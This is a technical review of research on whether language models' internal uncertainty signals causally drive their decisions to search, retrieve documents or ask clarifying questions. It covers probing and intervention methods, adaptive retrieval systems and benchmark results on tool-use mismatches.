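# Internal uncertainty signals and language-model decisions to retrieve, search or ask clarifying questions

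## What it means for an uncertainty signal to drive a decision

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can answer a question using information stored in its weights during training. Most current systems also let it search the web, retrieve documents from a database, pass the question to another model, or ask the user what they meant. These are *information-seeking actions*. A needless search wastes time and money, and a needless question annoys the user, but a model that answers too soon may state something false with confidence.

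Researchers can inspect a language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Some patterns in the activations, called *uncertainty signals*, track whether the model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, how likely its answer is to be right, or whether the question is ambiguous. It is much less clear whether the model's choice to search or ask a clarifying question depends on these signals or only correlates with them.

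Take the question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?", which Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use as their running example. For the 1967 film the answer is Sterling Holloway, and for the 2016 film it is Scarlett Johansson. A model with only one of these casts in its weights can give the name it has. A model with neither can search, and a model with both can ask the user which film they mean. If an uncertainty signal drives that choice, the following chain holds:

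question → uncertainty signal → decision → action

The question and what the model has learned together set the value of the signal. Later layers use that value to compute a leaning towards answering or seeking information, and this leaning determines whether the model writes an answer, a search call or a question to the user. Each step in this account is a causal claim. The step from signal to decision is the hard one to test, because difficult questions both raise the signal and make the model search. The signal and searching would therefore be correlated even if the decision depended on some other internal quantity that difficult questions also raise.

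### What "uncertainty" covers

The literature uses the word for at least four conditions, and they do not all call for the same action.

| Condition | In the example | Action it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model has no record of either cast | Search, retrieve, or hand the question to another answerer |
| Low confidence in a particular answer | The model produces "Scarlett Johansson" but gives it a low probability | Check that answer before giving it, or hand the question over |
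| Ambiguous wording | Two films fit the question | Ask which film the user means |
| Missing details | "Who voiced the snake in the version my daughter saw yesterday?" | Ask for the missing fact, or look it up if someone recorded it |

Missing knowledge and ambiguity roughly match an older division in statistics, between *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data could remove, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which belongs to the task itself. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, attach a different response to each: retrieval or deferral where a fact is missing, clarification where the request is ambiguous. The standard formula for separating them is

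H(E[p(y | x, θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and θ stands for the model's parameters. H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, and E denotes an average over the parameter settings that the training data leave plausible. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the spread within each setting. The second is the epistemic part, a mutual information that measures how much the settings disagree.

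A deployed language model has only one setting of its parameters, so the formula's second term, which measures disagreement between settings, is zero. The formula then counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. That is one reason to look inside the model. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ahdritz and co-workers in which small classifiers on a model's activations separated inherently unanswerable questions from questions that a larger model could answer. The output probabilities alone do not reveal that difference.

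Low confidence is a property of one candidate answer, and any of the other three conditions can cause it. A confidence score is *calibrated* if, among the answers that receive score p, a fraction p are correct. A score that always equals the model's overall accuracy is calibrated, but it does not help in deciding which answers to check because it is the same for every answer. A low probability for one string also does not necessarily mean low confidence in the fact, because equivalent answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" divide the probability between them.

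Ambiguity also depends on what the model knows. Tang and colleagues separate *world ambiguity*, the number of correct answers a question has, from *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers a given model can produce. If a model has learned only the 2016 cast, the question is ambiguous in the world, but the model has no second answer to consider. They found that larger models could produce more of the valid answers, though even the strongest fell well short of the full set. This matters when training a classifier on human labels of ambiguity, because those labels describe world ambiguity. If a model has no record of one of the films, it can respond to that ambiguity only through surface cues, such as a missing year.

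*QuestBench* (2025), a benchmark for question-asking, distinguishes missing details, which it calls *underspecification*, from ambiguity, and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sharpens the distinction. An ambiguous request leaves open which problem the user is posing, whereas an underspecified request poses a clear problem but omits something needed to solve it. Formally, a problem is underspecified if the stated facts and rules allow more than one value for the target. For example, if a player in a guessing game knows only that the animal can swim, it could be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle, and the player may need to ask about gills, eggs and feathers to tell them apart. The competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in its wording, but the wording of an underspecified request doesn't show that a detail is missing, and a model can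 fill the gap with an assumption and carry on. Its answer will often be correct anyway. On MediQ, a set of clinical cases, Huang and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter model answered roughly 60 to 70% correctly from the incomplete opening description alone.

An agent that lacks information should sometimes look it up instead of asking the user. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an airline customer who wants a later flight. Only the customer can say what "later" means, but the ticket number is in the airline's system, and an agent that asks for it wastes the customer's time. They also classified 19,022 events from a benchmark of simulated customer service. Of these, 89.1% concerned information on the world's side, like the ticket number, and 10.9% concerned information on the user's side, like the meaning of "later".

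Their method samples several readings of the user's goal and predicts the agent's next step under each. If the readings lead to different steps, the agent asks the user. If the readings agree but the step remains uncertain within each one, the agent checks its environment. Otherwise it acts. The method uses the same entropy split as above with the labels swapped, so disagreement between *readings* counts as aleatoric uncertainty, whereas disagreement between *parameter settings* counted as epistemic. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar separation using only a prompt, which requires the agent to write down one score for uncertainty about the request and another for confidence in its action. Both methods add a decision procedure to the model, and neither tests whether the model uses such uncertainty signals without one.

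### Reading and editing activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token position, and each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update at layer ℓ, which in simplified notation is

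h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the input plus the outputs of all earlier layers. An uncertainty signal from one layer is therefore available to later layers, and a researcher can change the signal by adding a vector to the stream.

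The simplest way to look for a signal is to train a *probe*, a small classifier, usually linear, on activations with known labels. The labels might be "the model gets this question right" or "the model searched". A linear probe computes p = σ(β·h + b), where h is the activation vector, β and b are fitted weights, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe works on new questions, this shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

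*Steering* changes the activations while the model runs. In the difference-of-means version the researcher averages the activations from runs that end in a search, subtracts the average from runs that end in an answer, and calls the result v. The edit is then

h′ = h + αv

with α setting the strength. Steering shows whether a push of that size in that direction changes what the model does.

*Ablation* removes a direction v from the model's activation h. The researcher scales v to length one, writes it v̂, and subtracts the part of h that lies along it: h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂. The result shows whether the behaviour persists without whatever that direction carried. Any edit can do general damage, so the test needs a control. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the experimenters also removed a random direction. This changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one half of the data and 44 of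 50 in the other, but the behaviour under study persisted, so general damage does not explain its decline when they removed the fitted direction. Setting the signal to zero may also give it a value it never otherwise takes, so some experiments substitute an average.

In *activation patching*, the replacement comes from another run. The researcher records the activation on a hard question and copies it into the same place while the model processes an easy one. If the model now searches, the difference between the two activations at that place was enough to carry the behaviour across. Patching can also be confined to a single direction:

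h′ = h(easy) + [v̂·(h(hard) − h(easy))]v̂

This moves the activation along v̂ by the amount the two questions differ in that direction, and leaves everything perpendicular to v̂ unchanged.

All of these methods need a direction, and *sparse autoencoders* can supply candidate directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that encodes an activation h as a long list z of mostly zero entries, then reconstructs h as Dz. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries. Each entry is a *latent*, and the matching column of D is its direction in the residual stream. A latent that is active mainly on questions the model gets wrong is a candidate uncertainty signal, and researchers can steer, ablate or patch its direction like any other.

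### Association, control, sufficiency and use

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) sorts the conclusions people draw from such experiments into four claims. One, *association*, means that the feature differs between the two kinds of input, including on inputs that weren't used to find it. Another, *control*, means that changing the feature changes the behaviour.

The other two claims are about how the model ordinarily works, so Che and Li test them only within the feature's *natural range*, the values it takes on real inputs without any intervention. *Sufficiency* means that setting the feature to its natural value reproduces the behaviour. Che and Li test this by installation, which takes the feature's value from a question that triggers the behaviour and puts it into a matched question that does not. *Use* means that the model's own computation depends on the feature. One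 test for use is removal, which puts the value from the non-triggering question into the triggering one. Che and Li express the degree of both sufficiency and use as fractions of the natural difference in behaviour.

Probes establish only association. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that the probe is trained after the model is finished, so nothing ties what the probe extracts to what the model does with it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a tiny network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three intermediate values, i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output is a copy of the second value. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first value and k perfectly from the third, but neither of those two values affects the output.

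Trained networks show the same split. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked sparse-autoencoder features by their alignment with a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Ablating the features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than ablating an equal number that ranked high only for probe alignment.

A component can also affect a model's output even when a probe can decode little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image models that count objects. Patching middle-layer activations at the objects' positions flipped the prediction, although a probe could recover little about the count from them. A probe could recover the count from final-layer activations at the same positions, but patching those had no effect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sensibly concludes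 that probes should only generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

### Three models that search on the same questions

Interventions can mislead too, and a small example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a model has an internal uncertainty signal u and another variable w, which might track how obscure the names in a question are. Both equal 0.2 on easy questions and 0.8 on hard ones. The model searches if its score is positive and answers otherwise. Three models compute the score differently:

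| | Model A: 4u − 2 | Model B: 4w − 2 | Model C: 4w − 2 + max(0, u − 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, no edit | −1.2, answers | −1.2, answers | −1.2, answers |
| Hard question, no edit | 1.2, searches | 1.2, searches | 1.2, searches |
| Easy question, add 10 to u | 38.8, searches | −1.2, answers | 4.0, searches |
| Easy question, set u to 0.8 | 1.2, searches | −1.2, answers | −1.2, answers |
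| Hard question, set u to 0.2 | −1.2, answers | 1.2, searches | 1.2, searches |

A probe that predicts a search whenever u exceeds 0.5 is right every time, in all three models. Yet Model B ignores u altogether.

Adding 10 to u distinguishes Model B from the other two models, but it doesn't distinguish A from C. In Model C, u can trigger a search only when it exceeds 5. It never exceeds 0.8 on a real question, so it plays no part in the decisions Model C makes without intervention. When u is set to 0.8, its value on hard questions, Model A searches and Model C does not. Lowering u on a hard question also distinguishes them, since it stops the search only in Model A (last row).

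Even together, a perfect probe and a strong steering effect do not show that a model relies on the signal. The size of the intervention must also be compared with the signal's natural range. If an experimenter raised u gradually, Model A would switch just above 0.5, which is inside that range, while Model C would switch only above 6.2, nearly eight times the highest value u reaches without intervention. Readers cannot see this difference if a paper reports only the strongest setting.

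In practice, steering usually changes more than u. Both u and w are 0.6 higher on hard questions than on easy ones, so a difference-of-means vector would contain both. Adding that vector once to an easy question, a change no larger than the natural difference, makes all three models search, including Model B. The experimenter might then attribute to the uncertainty signal an effect that came entirely from w.

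A model can also use a signal that is not sufficient to trigger a search. A hypothetical Model D searches if either 4u − 2 or 4w − 2 is positive, and a hypothetical Model E searches only if both are. Raising u to 0.8 on an easy question makes D search but not E. Lowering u to 0.2 on a hard question stops E from searching but not D, because w is still high, so removal detects the use of u only in E even though both models use it.

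For cases like D, Che and Li accept a second kind of evidence for use, called downstream rescue. The researcher makes an edit early in the network that changes both the signal and the behaviour, then restores only the signal later in the network and measures how much of the behaviour returns. If the early edit lowers both u and w to 0.2 on a hard question, Model D stops searching, and restoring u to 0.8 makes it search again. In Model E, restoring u has no effect. A null result from either test is therefore weak evidence against use.

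Model C is plausible. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) showed that patching along a single direction can activate a normally dormant pathway, even without an unusually large change. In its small example, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) restates, an input x produces the internal state (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. Only the third number determines the output, because the first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

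Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, from an input x to an input x + 1, adds one half to each of the first two numbers. The output rises by 1, as it would if the experimenter copied the whole state, but the edit is only half as long as the difference between the two states. It works because it gives the second number a value that no real input gives it.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in a real model's MLP layer. Patching along it cut the gap between the model's scores for two candidate words by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer widened the gap by 8%. Patching one direction should not have more effect than patching the whole layer, so this result signals a problem. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to it, though *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the residual-stream direction they endorse as faithful also has a larger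 effect than patching the whole state. Che and Li, who edit the residual stream, concede a related limit, which is that a feature can have a natural value while the activation around it is one that no real input would produce.

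## Retrieval systems that read uncertainty from outside the model

Engineers can make a search depend on an uncertainty signal without leaving the decision to the model. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system fetches documents and puts them in the model's input before the model answers. Doing this for every question is slow, and an irrelevant passage can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Adaptive retrieval* systems therefore search only some of the time. A separate program, the controller, computes an uncertainty score U from the model's outputs or activations and applies a rule:

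search if U > δ; otherwise let the model answer

The engineers choose both the score and the threshold δ. The model supplies the numbers that go into the score, but it does not request the search.

### Token probabilities as the trigger

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, an early system of this kind. The model first drafts its next sentence without any documents. The controller keeps the draft if every token has a probability of at least θ. Otherwise, it removes the improbable tokens, searches with the remaining text, and has the model rewrite the sentence using the retrieved documents.

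On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia (for example, "Why did the founder of Versus die?"), a GPT-3.5 model's answer matched the reference exactly on 28.2% of questions without retrieval, 39.4% with a single search at the start, and 51.0% with FLARE. Much of that gain came from FLARE's choice of search query. A version that searched at every sentence reached 48.8% when the query was the whole drafted sentence, compared with 39.0% when it was the previous sentence.

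Jiang and colleagues also let the model decide when to search. Examples in the prompt showed it how to write a search request into its answer, and the system ran the search. This version scored 42.4%, but it also used different queries, so we can't judge from the gap between 42.4% and 51.0% how well the model timed its searches.

*Deep Research* (2025), a survey, describes how retrieval systems moved from using token probabilities to using internal states, and then to models trained with reinforcement learning to decide when to search. The older triggers remain in use. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) compares the likelihood of a draft answer with a threshold. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) prompts the model to state its confidence, because none of the three commercial endpoints it tested returned usable token probabilities.

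### SeaKR: agreement between twenty hidden states

One reason to look inside is that a low token probability may reflect several ways of wording the same answer. Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SEAKR*, instead measure how well the model's hidden states agree across repeated attempts at the same reasoning step. Their system, SeaKR, works as follows:

1. The model attempts the next step 20 times from the same input, without new documents.
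2. From each attempt, the controller takes the middle-layer activation at the end-of-text token. This token can attend to everything before it, so its activation carries information about the whole attempt.
3. The controller puts the dot products of all pairs of activations into a 20 × 20 table, the *Gram matrix* G, with entries G(i, j) = h(i)·h(j). It regularises the matrix and takes the determinant as the uncertainty score.
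4. If the score exceeds the threshold, the controller searches, using a draft of the step with the improbable tokens removed.
5. It scores the model's uncertainty again with each of the top three passages in the input, and keeps the passage that gives the lowest score.

The determinant measures how spread out the activations are. For two activations of length one at an angle φ, it equals 1 − cos²φ, or sin²φ, before regularisation, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For twenty activations, it is the squared volume of the box they span. Yao and colleagues report negative scores and use a search threshold of −6. A determinant of this kind cannot be negative, so the scores are presumably logarithms.

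One test question was whether Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville lived longer. The model drafted a birth date of 7 July 1929 for Jodorowsky, with a score of −4.4, so the controller searched. The search engine's top passage left the score almost unchanged at −4.37. The second passage, which contained the correct date of 17 February 1929, lowered it to −4.91.

With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, SeaKR reached an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) of 36.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The best earlier adaptive system, DRAGIN, scored 30.0. DRAGIN resembles FLARE but ignores common words like "the" and uses attention weights to write its queries. The timing of SeaKR's searches accounts for little of its lead. When Yao and colleagues made SeaKR search at every step, F1 fell by only 2.1 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, 0.5 on HotpotQA (another set of multi-step questions) and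 0.3 on Natural Questions (real search-engine queries). Stopping SeaKR from choosing among passages lowered F1 more on the same datasets, by 2.8, 1.5 and 1.1 points.

The model itself could not use this score either, because each attempt produces one end-of-text activation and a program must compare twenty of them to compute the score. Some other signal within a single run might correlate with the spread, but researchers would have to find and test it separately.

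### CtrlA: reading confidence and steering honesty

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRLA*, use a quantity that exists within a single run. They give a model the same statement under two instructions, to pretend to be a confident person and to pretend to be an unconfident one. At every layer, they subtract one set of activations from the other, token by token. The first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most, is the confidence direction, v_c. They find an honesty direction, v_h, the same way, with "honest" and "dishonest" in the instructions.

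CtrlA uses the two directions differently. It only reads the confidence direction. For token k, it averages the projection over all L layers:

m(k) = (1/L) Σ h(k, ℓ)·v_c(ℓ)

The controller rescales this number using the scores of earlier tokens and subtracts a threshold. It searches if the result is negative for any token that carries new information, which excludes common words and anything the model has already written.

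CtrlA uses the honesty direction for steering, adding 0.3·v_h to the activations at every layer and token. This is meant to stop the model from making up plausible answers when it lacks knowledge. The steered model refuses to answer more often, but the trigger can miss these refusals because the model is confident when it writes that it does not know. Liu and colleagues therefore added a text-matching rule that detects refusals. The need for this rule suggests that the confidence direction tracks confidence in the words being written, which can be high even when the model lacks the answer.

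The researchers tested the confidence direction on 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions. It correctly classified 47 of the answerable questions and 42 of the unanswerable ones. The researchers wrote the answerable questions and took the unanswerable ones from an existing dataset, so differences in style may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

Turning honesty steering off lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 58.5% on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. This is causal evidence that the honesty direction affects accuracy, but steering changes both the model's text and the input to the confidence trigger, so the result can't show how much of the effect comes from search timing.

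We would learn even less about how the model decides by steering the confidence direction. If a researcher pushed a token's confidence score below the threshold, CtrlA would search only because Liu and colleagues wrote a rule that triggers a search when the score is that low. The engineers built the links from signal to decision and from decision to action. A trigger that works well is evidence that the signal is informative, which is the claim of association from the previous section, but not that the model would use the signal if it had to decide for itself.

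### Two probes, two responses

The controller cannot use a single score to determine why the model is uncertain. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes two regression probes, which predict a number instead of a category. Both use the hidden states from a single pass over the question.

One probe estimates *insufficiency*. Its training target is the number of times the fact occurs in the model's pretraining data, and a low predicted count means high insufficiency. The other estimates *ambiguity or conflict*. If the training data contain n(i) occurrences of version i of an answer, and p(i) is that version's share of the total, the target is the entropy

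H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

A fact with one version has an entropy of 0, and a fact with four equally common versions has an entropy of 2 bits.

The examples come from football. If the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English club, hardly appears in the training data, insufficiency is high and the system retrieves documents. For Chelsea, the training data includes several coaches, each of whom was the right answer at some time. Ambiguity is therefore high, and the system has the model reason at greater length, for example by listing the candidates and picking the most recent. If both insufficiency and ambiguity are low, the model answers directly.

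The results so far don't test the two probes. On Natural Questions, Dey and colleagues triggered retrieval with two existing scores, semantic entropy (the spread of meanings across sampled answers) and a measure built from token entropies. Semantic entropy beat never retrieving by 5.9% and always retrieving by 3.3%, while the token-entropy measure beat them by 4.7% and 2.1%. These gains support selective retrieval but don't show whether the probes can separate missing knowledge from conflicting knowledge. The probes' training targets also describe the data rather than what the model learned from it, so a probe could do well just by recognising obscure names.

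*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) extends the same external design to tools other than document search. It trains a probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether the model needs a tool.

### Accuracy and cost against simpler estimates

In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared 8 recent adaptive retrieval methods with 27 standard uncertainty estimates, all on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 500 questions from each of six datasets and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. For each standard estimate, a trained classifier turned the score into a decision to search or not.

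The table gives results for one single-step and one multi-step dataset. Mean entropy is the average uncertainty over the tokens of a draft answer. IRCoT uses no uncertainty score and keeps searching after each reasoning step until it has an answer. The last row is an oracle that searches exactly when the model needs to. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, a follow-up by Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), reports this result for the same model and datasets. Calls and searches are averages per question.

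| Method | Natural Questions: correct | Model calls | Searches | 2WikiMultihopQA: correct | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 1.0 | 0 | 31.8% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 37.4% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mean entropy | 49.8% | 1.9 | 0.88 | 37.8% | 1.9 | 0.93 |
| FLARE | 45.0% | 3.1 | 2.07 | 42.4% | 3.9 | 2.85 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% | 4.5 | 2.24 | 45.6% | 5.8 | 2.92 |
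| SeaKR | 40.6% | 14.6 | 1.00 | 39.8% | 12.3 | 2.44 |
| IRCoT | 47.8% | 2.7 | 2.70 | 45.4% | 4.4 | 4.38 |
| Oracle | 60.8% | 1.6 | 0.55 | 50.0% | 1.7 | 0.68 |

On Natural Questions, mean entropy beat all four of the more elaborate systems in the table with fewer model calls. The best of the 27 estimates reached 51.2% with 0.81 searches per question. SeaKR made 14.6 model calls and did worse than never searching. On 2WikiMultihopQA, searching several times helped a great deal. IRCoT, which doesn't use uncertainty, did about as well there as DRAGIN, but DRAGIN needed a third fewer searches. Dhole (2025), in *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?*, found a similar reduction with an older GPT-3 model on 75 questions from that dataset. A trigger based on disagreement between sampled answers cut searches from about 4.6 to 2.2 per question, while F1 fell from 0.581 to 0.561.

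Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how well each score identified the questions that the model gets wrong without documents. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. SeaKR scored 0.64, 0.77 and 0.78 on the three single-step datasets but only 0.37, 0.55 and 0.56 on the three multi-step ones, where mean entropy scored between 0.64 and 0.70. DRAGIN scored between 0.46 and 0.58 on all six datasets, although it was among the most accurate systems on 2WikiMultihopQA. A retrieval system's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how informative its uncertainty score is. SeaKR's score was informative on single-step questions, but the system still averaged one search per question.

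Marina and colleagues then tested whether the controller needs information from the model. They trained classifiers on features of the question, such as its type and how many Wikipedia page views its entities receive. On each of the six datasets, at least one group of these features worked about as well as the uncertainty estimates. Many of the classifiers searched nearly every time, however, which weakens the result because always searching is a strong baseline. On Natural Questions, the page-view classifier searched on 92% of questions and got 49.8% right.

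Marina and colleagues found that on simple questions, real uncertainty scores correlate strongly with several of their question features. This matters for the causal question because a model that has learned to search could be responding to either the uncertainty or the features. In the invented example of the previous section, Model B searched in response to w, the obscurity of the names in a question, and ignored the uncertainty signal u.

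### Training a model to decide for itself

Some systems remove the controller and train the model to write its own search requests. Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, use uncertainty only to compute rewards during training. Their measure is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a local conclusion, such as the answer to one sub-question:

U = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | everything before it)

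Before training, they sampled 32 conclusions at each of 50,000 points where the model had searched, leaving out the passages it had just retrieved. Accuracy generally fell as uncertainty U rose. They used this relationship to fit a curve that converts U into an estimated reliability R between 0 and 1.

During training, each decision earns a score:

- If the model continues without searching, the score is R − b, where b is a fixed reference level.
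- If it searches, the score is R(with the passages) − R(without them), for the same query.

If b is 0.5, continuing from a state with reliability 0.8 scores 0.3, and continuing from one with reliability 0.2 scores −0.3. A search that raises reliability from 0.2 to 0.7 scores 0.5, but one that raises it from 0.80 to 0.82 scores almost nothing. The training algorithm averages these scores over each attempt at a question, adds them to rewards for a correct answer and a valid format, and makes the better attempts more likely. After training, the model runs without any of this.

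Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 69.3% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, against 67.2% for HiPRAG, an earlier training method that discourages redundant searches. It made 6.8% fewer searches overall than their reimplementation of HiPRAG, with 20.9% fewer on single-step questions but 6.6% more on multi-step ones. It searched more often as uncertainty rose. At low uncertainty it searched less often than HiPRAG, and at high uncertainty both searched often.

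Here the model itself starts the search, which is closer to this report's question than any external trigger. But the finding is a correlation between search frequency and a score that Sun and colleagues compute by sampling. Their reward favours searching where reliability is low, regardless of how the model recognises those cases. The model could produce the same rising curve by learning to read an internal uncertainty signal or by learning that obscure names and multi-step wording tend to go with low reliability.

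### Does training create an internal link?

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, looked for changes inside trained models. They trained one model to state a confidence p after its answer, with a reward of 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when the model states p = q. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049. They trained another model to write an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning.

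Confidence training left the model's internal representations largely intact, and Guo and colleagues conclude that it sharpened a structure that was already there. Marker training changed the late layers more. Both findings are consistent with training strengthening the link from an existing signal to the output, but they come from comparing activations before and after training, not from editing them. The retrieval system built on the marker is only partly internal, because a probe on the hidden states makes the final decision to search.

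*Retrieval as Generation* (2026) trains a model to begin with either a "retrieve" token or an "answer" token. Just before that choice, the model's hidden states form two distinct clusters. The model computes each token's score from its last hidden state, so some separation between the states that lead to "retrieve" and those that lead to "answer" is unavoidable. The clusters reflect the coming action and would appear whether the choice depended on the model's uncertainty or on the wording of the question.

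A better test would change what the model knows and keep the question the same. *SAAS* (2026), another method for training search decisions, sets its rewards by comparing runs of the current model with and without search, because a question that once needed a search may stop needing one as training proceeds. Researchers could create such a change deliberately by teaching a trained model one obscure fact, without search examples, and asking about it in the same words before and after. If the model stops searching for that fact but still searches for equally obscure ones, the wording cannot explain the change.

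That would show that the decision depends on the model's knowledge, but not which activations carry the dependence. For that, researchers could apply Che and Li's installation test to an uncertainty signal u that is present before the search decision, moving its value from a hard question to a matched easy one. The strength of the link is then

s = [P(search | easy, u from hard) − P(search | easy)] / [P(search | hard) − P(search | easy)]

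Researchers would measure s before and after search training. If a probe reads u equally well both times but s rises from 0.1 to 0.6, training has made searching more responsive to the signal. If s stays at 0.1 while the model's searches become better timed, something other than this signal probably caused the improvement, although s can also be low when the signal works only in combination with others. The edit must also leave the model's tendency to search unchanged at the point where it is made. Otherwise it would change the decision directly, and s would be high even in a model that doesn't use its uncertainty to decide when to search.

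## Models that register a need for a tool and do not act on it

Models with no special training in when to search often do not concentrate their searches on questions they cannot answer, as they would if missing knowledge drove the decision. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, a search tool and asked it about little-known people and places. It answered 29% of the questions correctly and almost never searched. Its probability of starting a tool call was nearly the same for obscure subjects as for famous ones.

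When a model fails to use a tool it needs, its activations may contain no usable record of what it lacks, or they may contain one that has little influence on its decision. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, and call it a *knowing-doing gap*.

### Tool need in four models

Earlier benchmarks labelled each question as needing a tool or not, with the same label for every model. Cheng and colleagues instead define *tool need* separately for each model. The model answers each question ten times without tools, with some randomness in its sampling, and counts as needing a tool for that question if at least one answer is wrong. The researchers then offer the tool and record whether the model calls it.

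Two Qwen3 models and two Llama 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, were tested on two tasks. They had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a dataset that invites common misconceptions. A *mismatch*, in which the model skipped a needed tool call or made a needless one, occurred on 26.5 to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of the TruthfulQA questions.

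No single bias explains these errors. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 1,526 problems that it could reliably solve alone, and failed to call it on only 140 that it couldn't. Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it on 1,559 problems where it needed help. For the search task, Cheng and colleagues' counts give the following rates:

| Model | Searched when it needed to | Searched when it didn't | Mismatch | Mismatch if it had never searched |
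|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 18% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 34% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 21% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 17% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

All four models searched more often when they needed to, but the link between need and action was so weak that each would have had fewer mismatches if it had never searched.

The definition of need is strict, because one failure in ten runs is enough for a question to count as needing a search. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of failing at least once, although answering directly would usually work. The average share of TruthfulQA questions counted as needing a tool rose from 22.5% with five runs to 31.4% with fifteen. Some of the mismatches are therefore reasonable decisions to answer from memory.

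### Reading need from the activations

Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. One set of probes predicted need and another predicted whether the model would call the tool. They trained on 70% of the questions and scored the probes on the rest with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

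where TP and TN count correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN count the errors. It equals 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses, even when one label is much more common than the other.

On arithmetic, the need probes exceeded 0.4 across wide regions of the middle and late layers in most of the models. On TruthfulQA, they exceeded 0.4 only in much smaller regions, mainly near the end of the question in the two Llama models. The action probes exceeded 0.4 almost everywhere on both tasks. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, need probes reached 0.4 at 86% of the tested positions on arithmetic but only 40% on TruthfulQA.

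Cheng and colleagues suggest that need is easier to decode on arithmetic because a problem's difficulty is visible in its text. Their problems range from "21 + 59" to products of three-digit numbers and sums with up to 39 terms. A probe could predict need fairly well from the number of digits and terms, without any information about the model's own abilities. TruthfulQA offers fewer such cues, so a successful probe there is better evidence of self-knowledge, but the probes are weaker on that dataset.

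### Two nearly perpendicular directions

Each probe's weights form a vector. Cheng and colleagues compared the need probe's weights, w_need, with the action probe's, w_act, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos = (w_need · w_act) / (‖w_need‖ ‖w_act‖)

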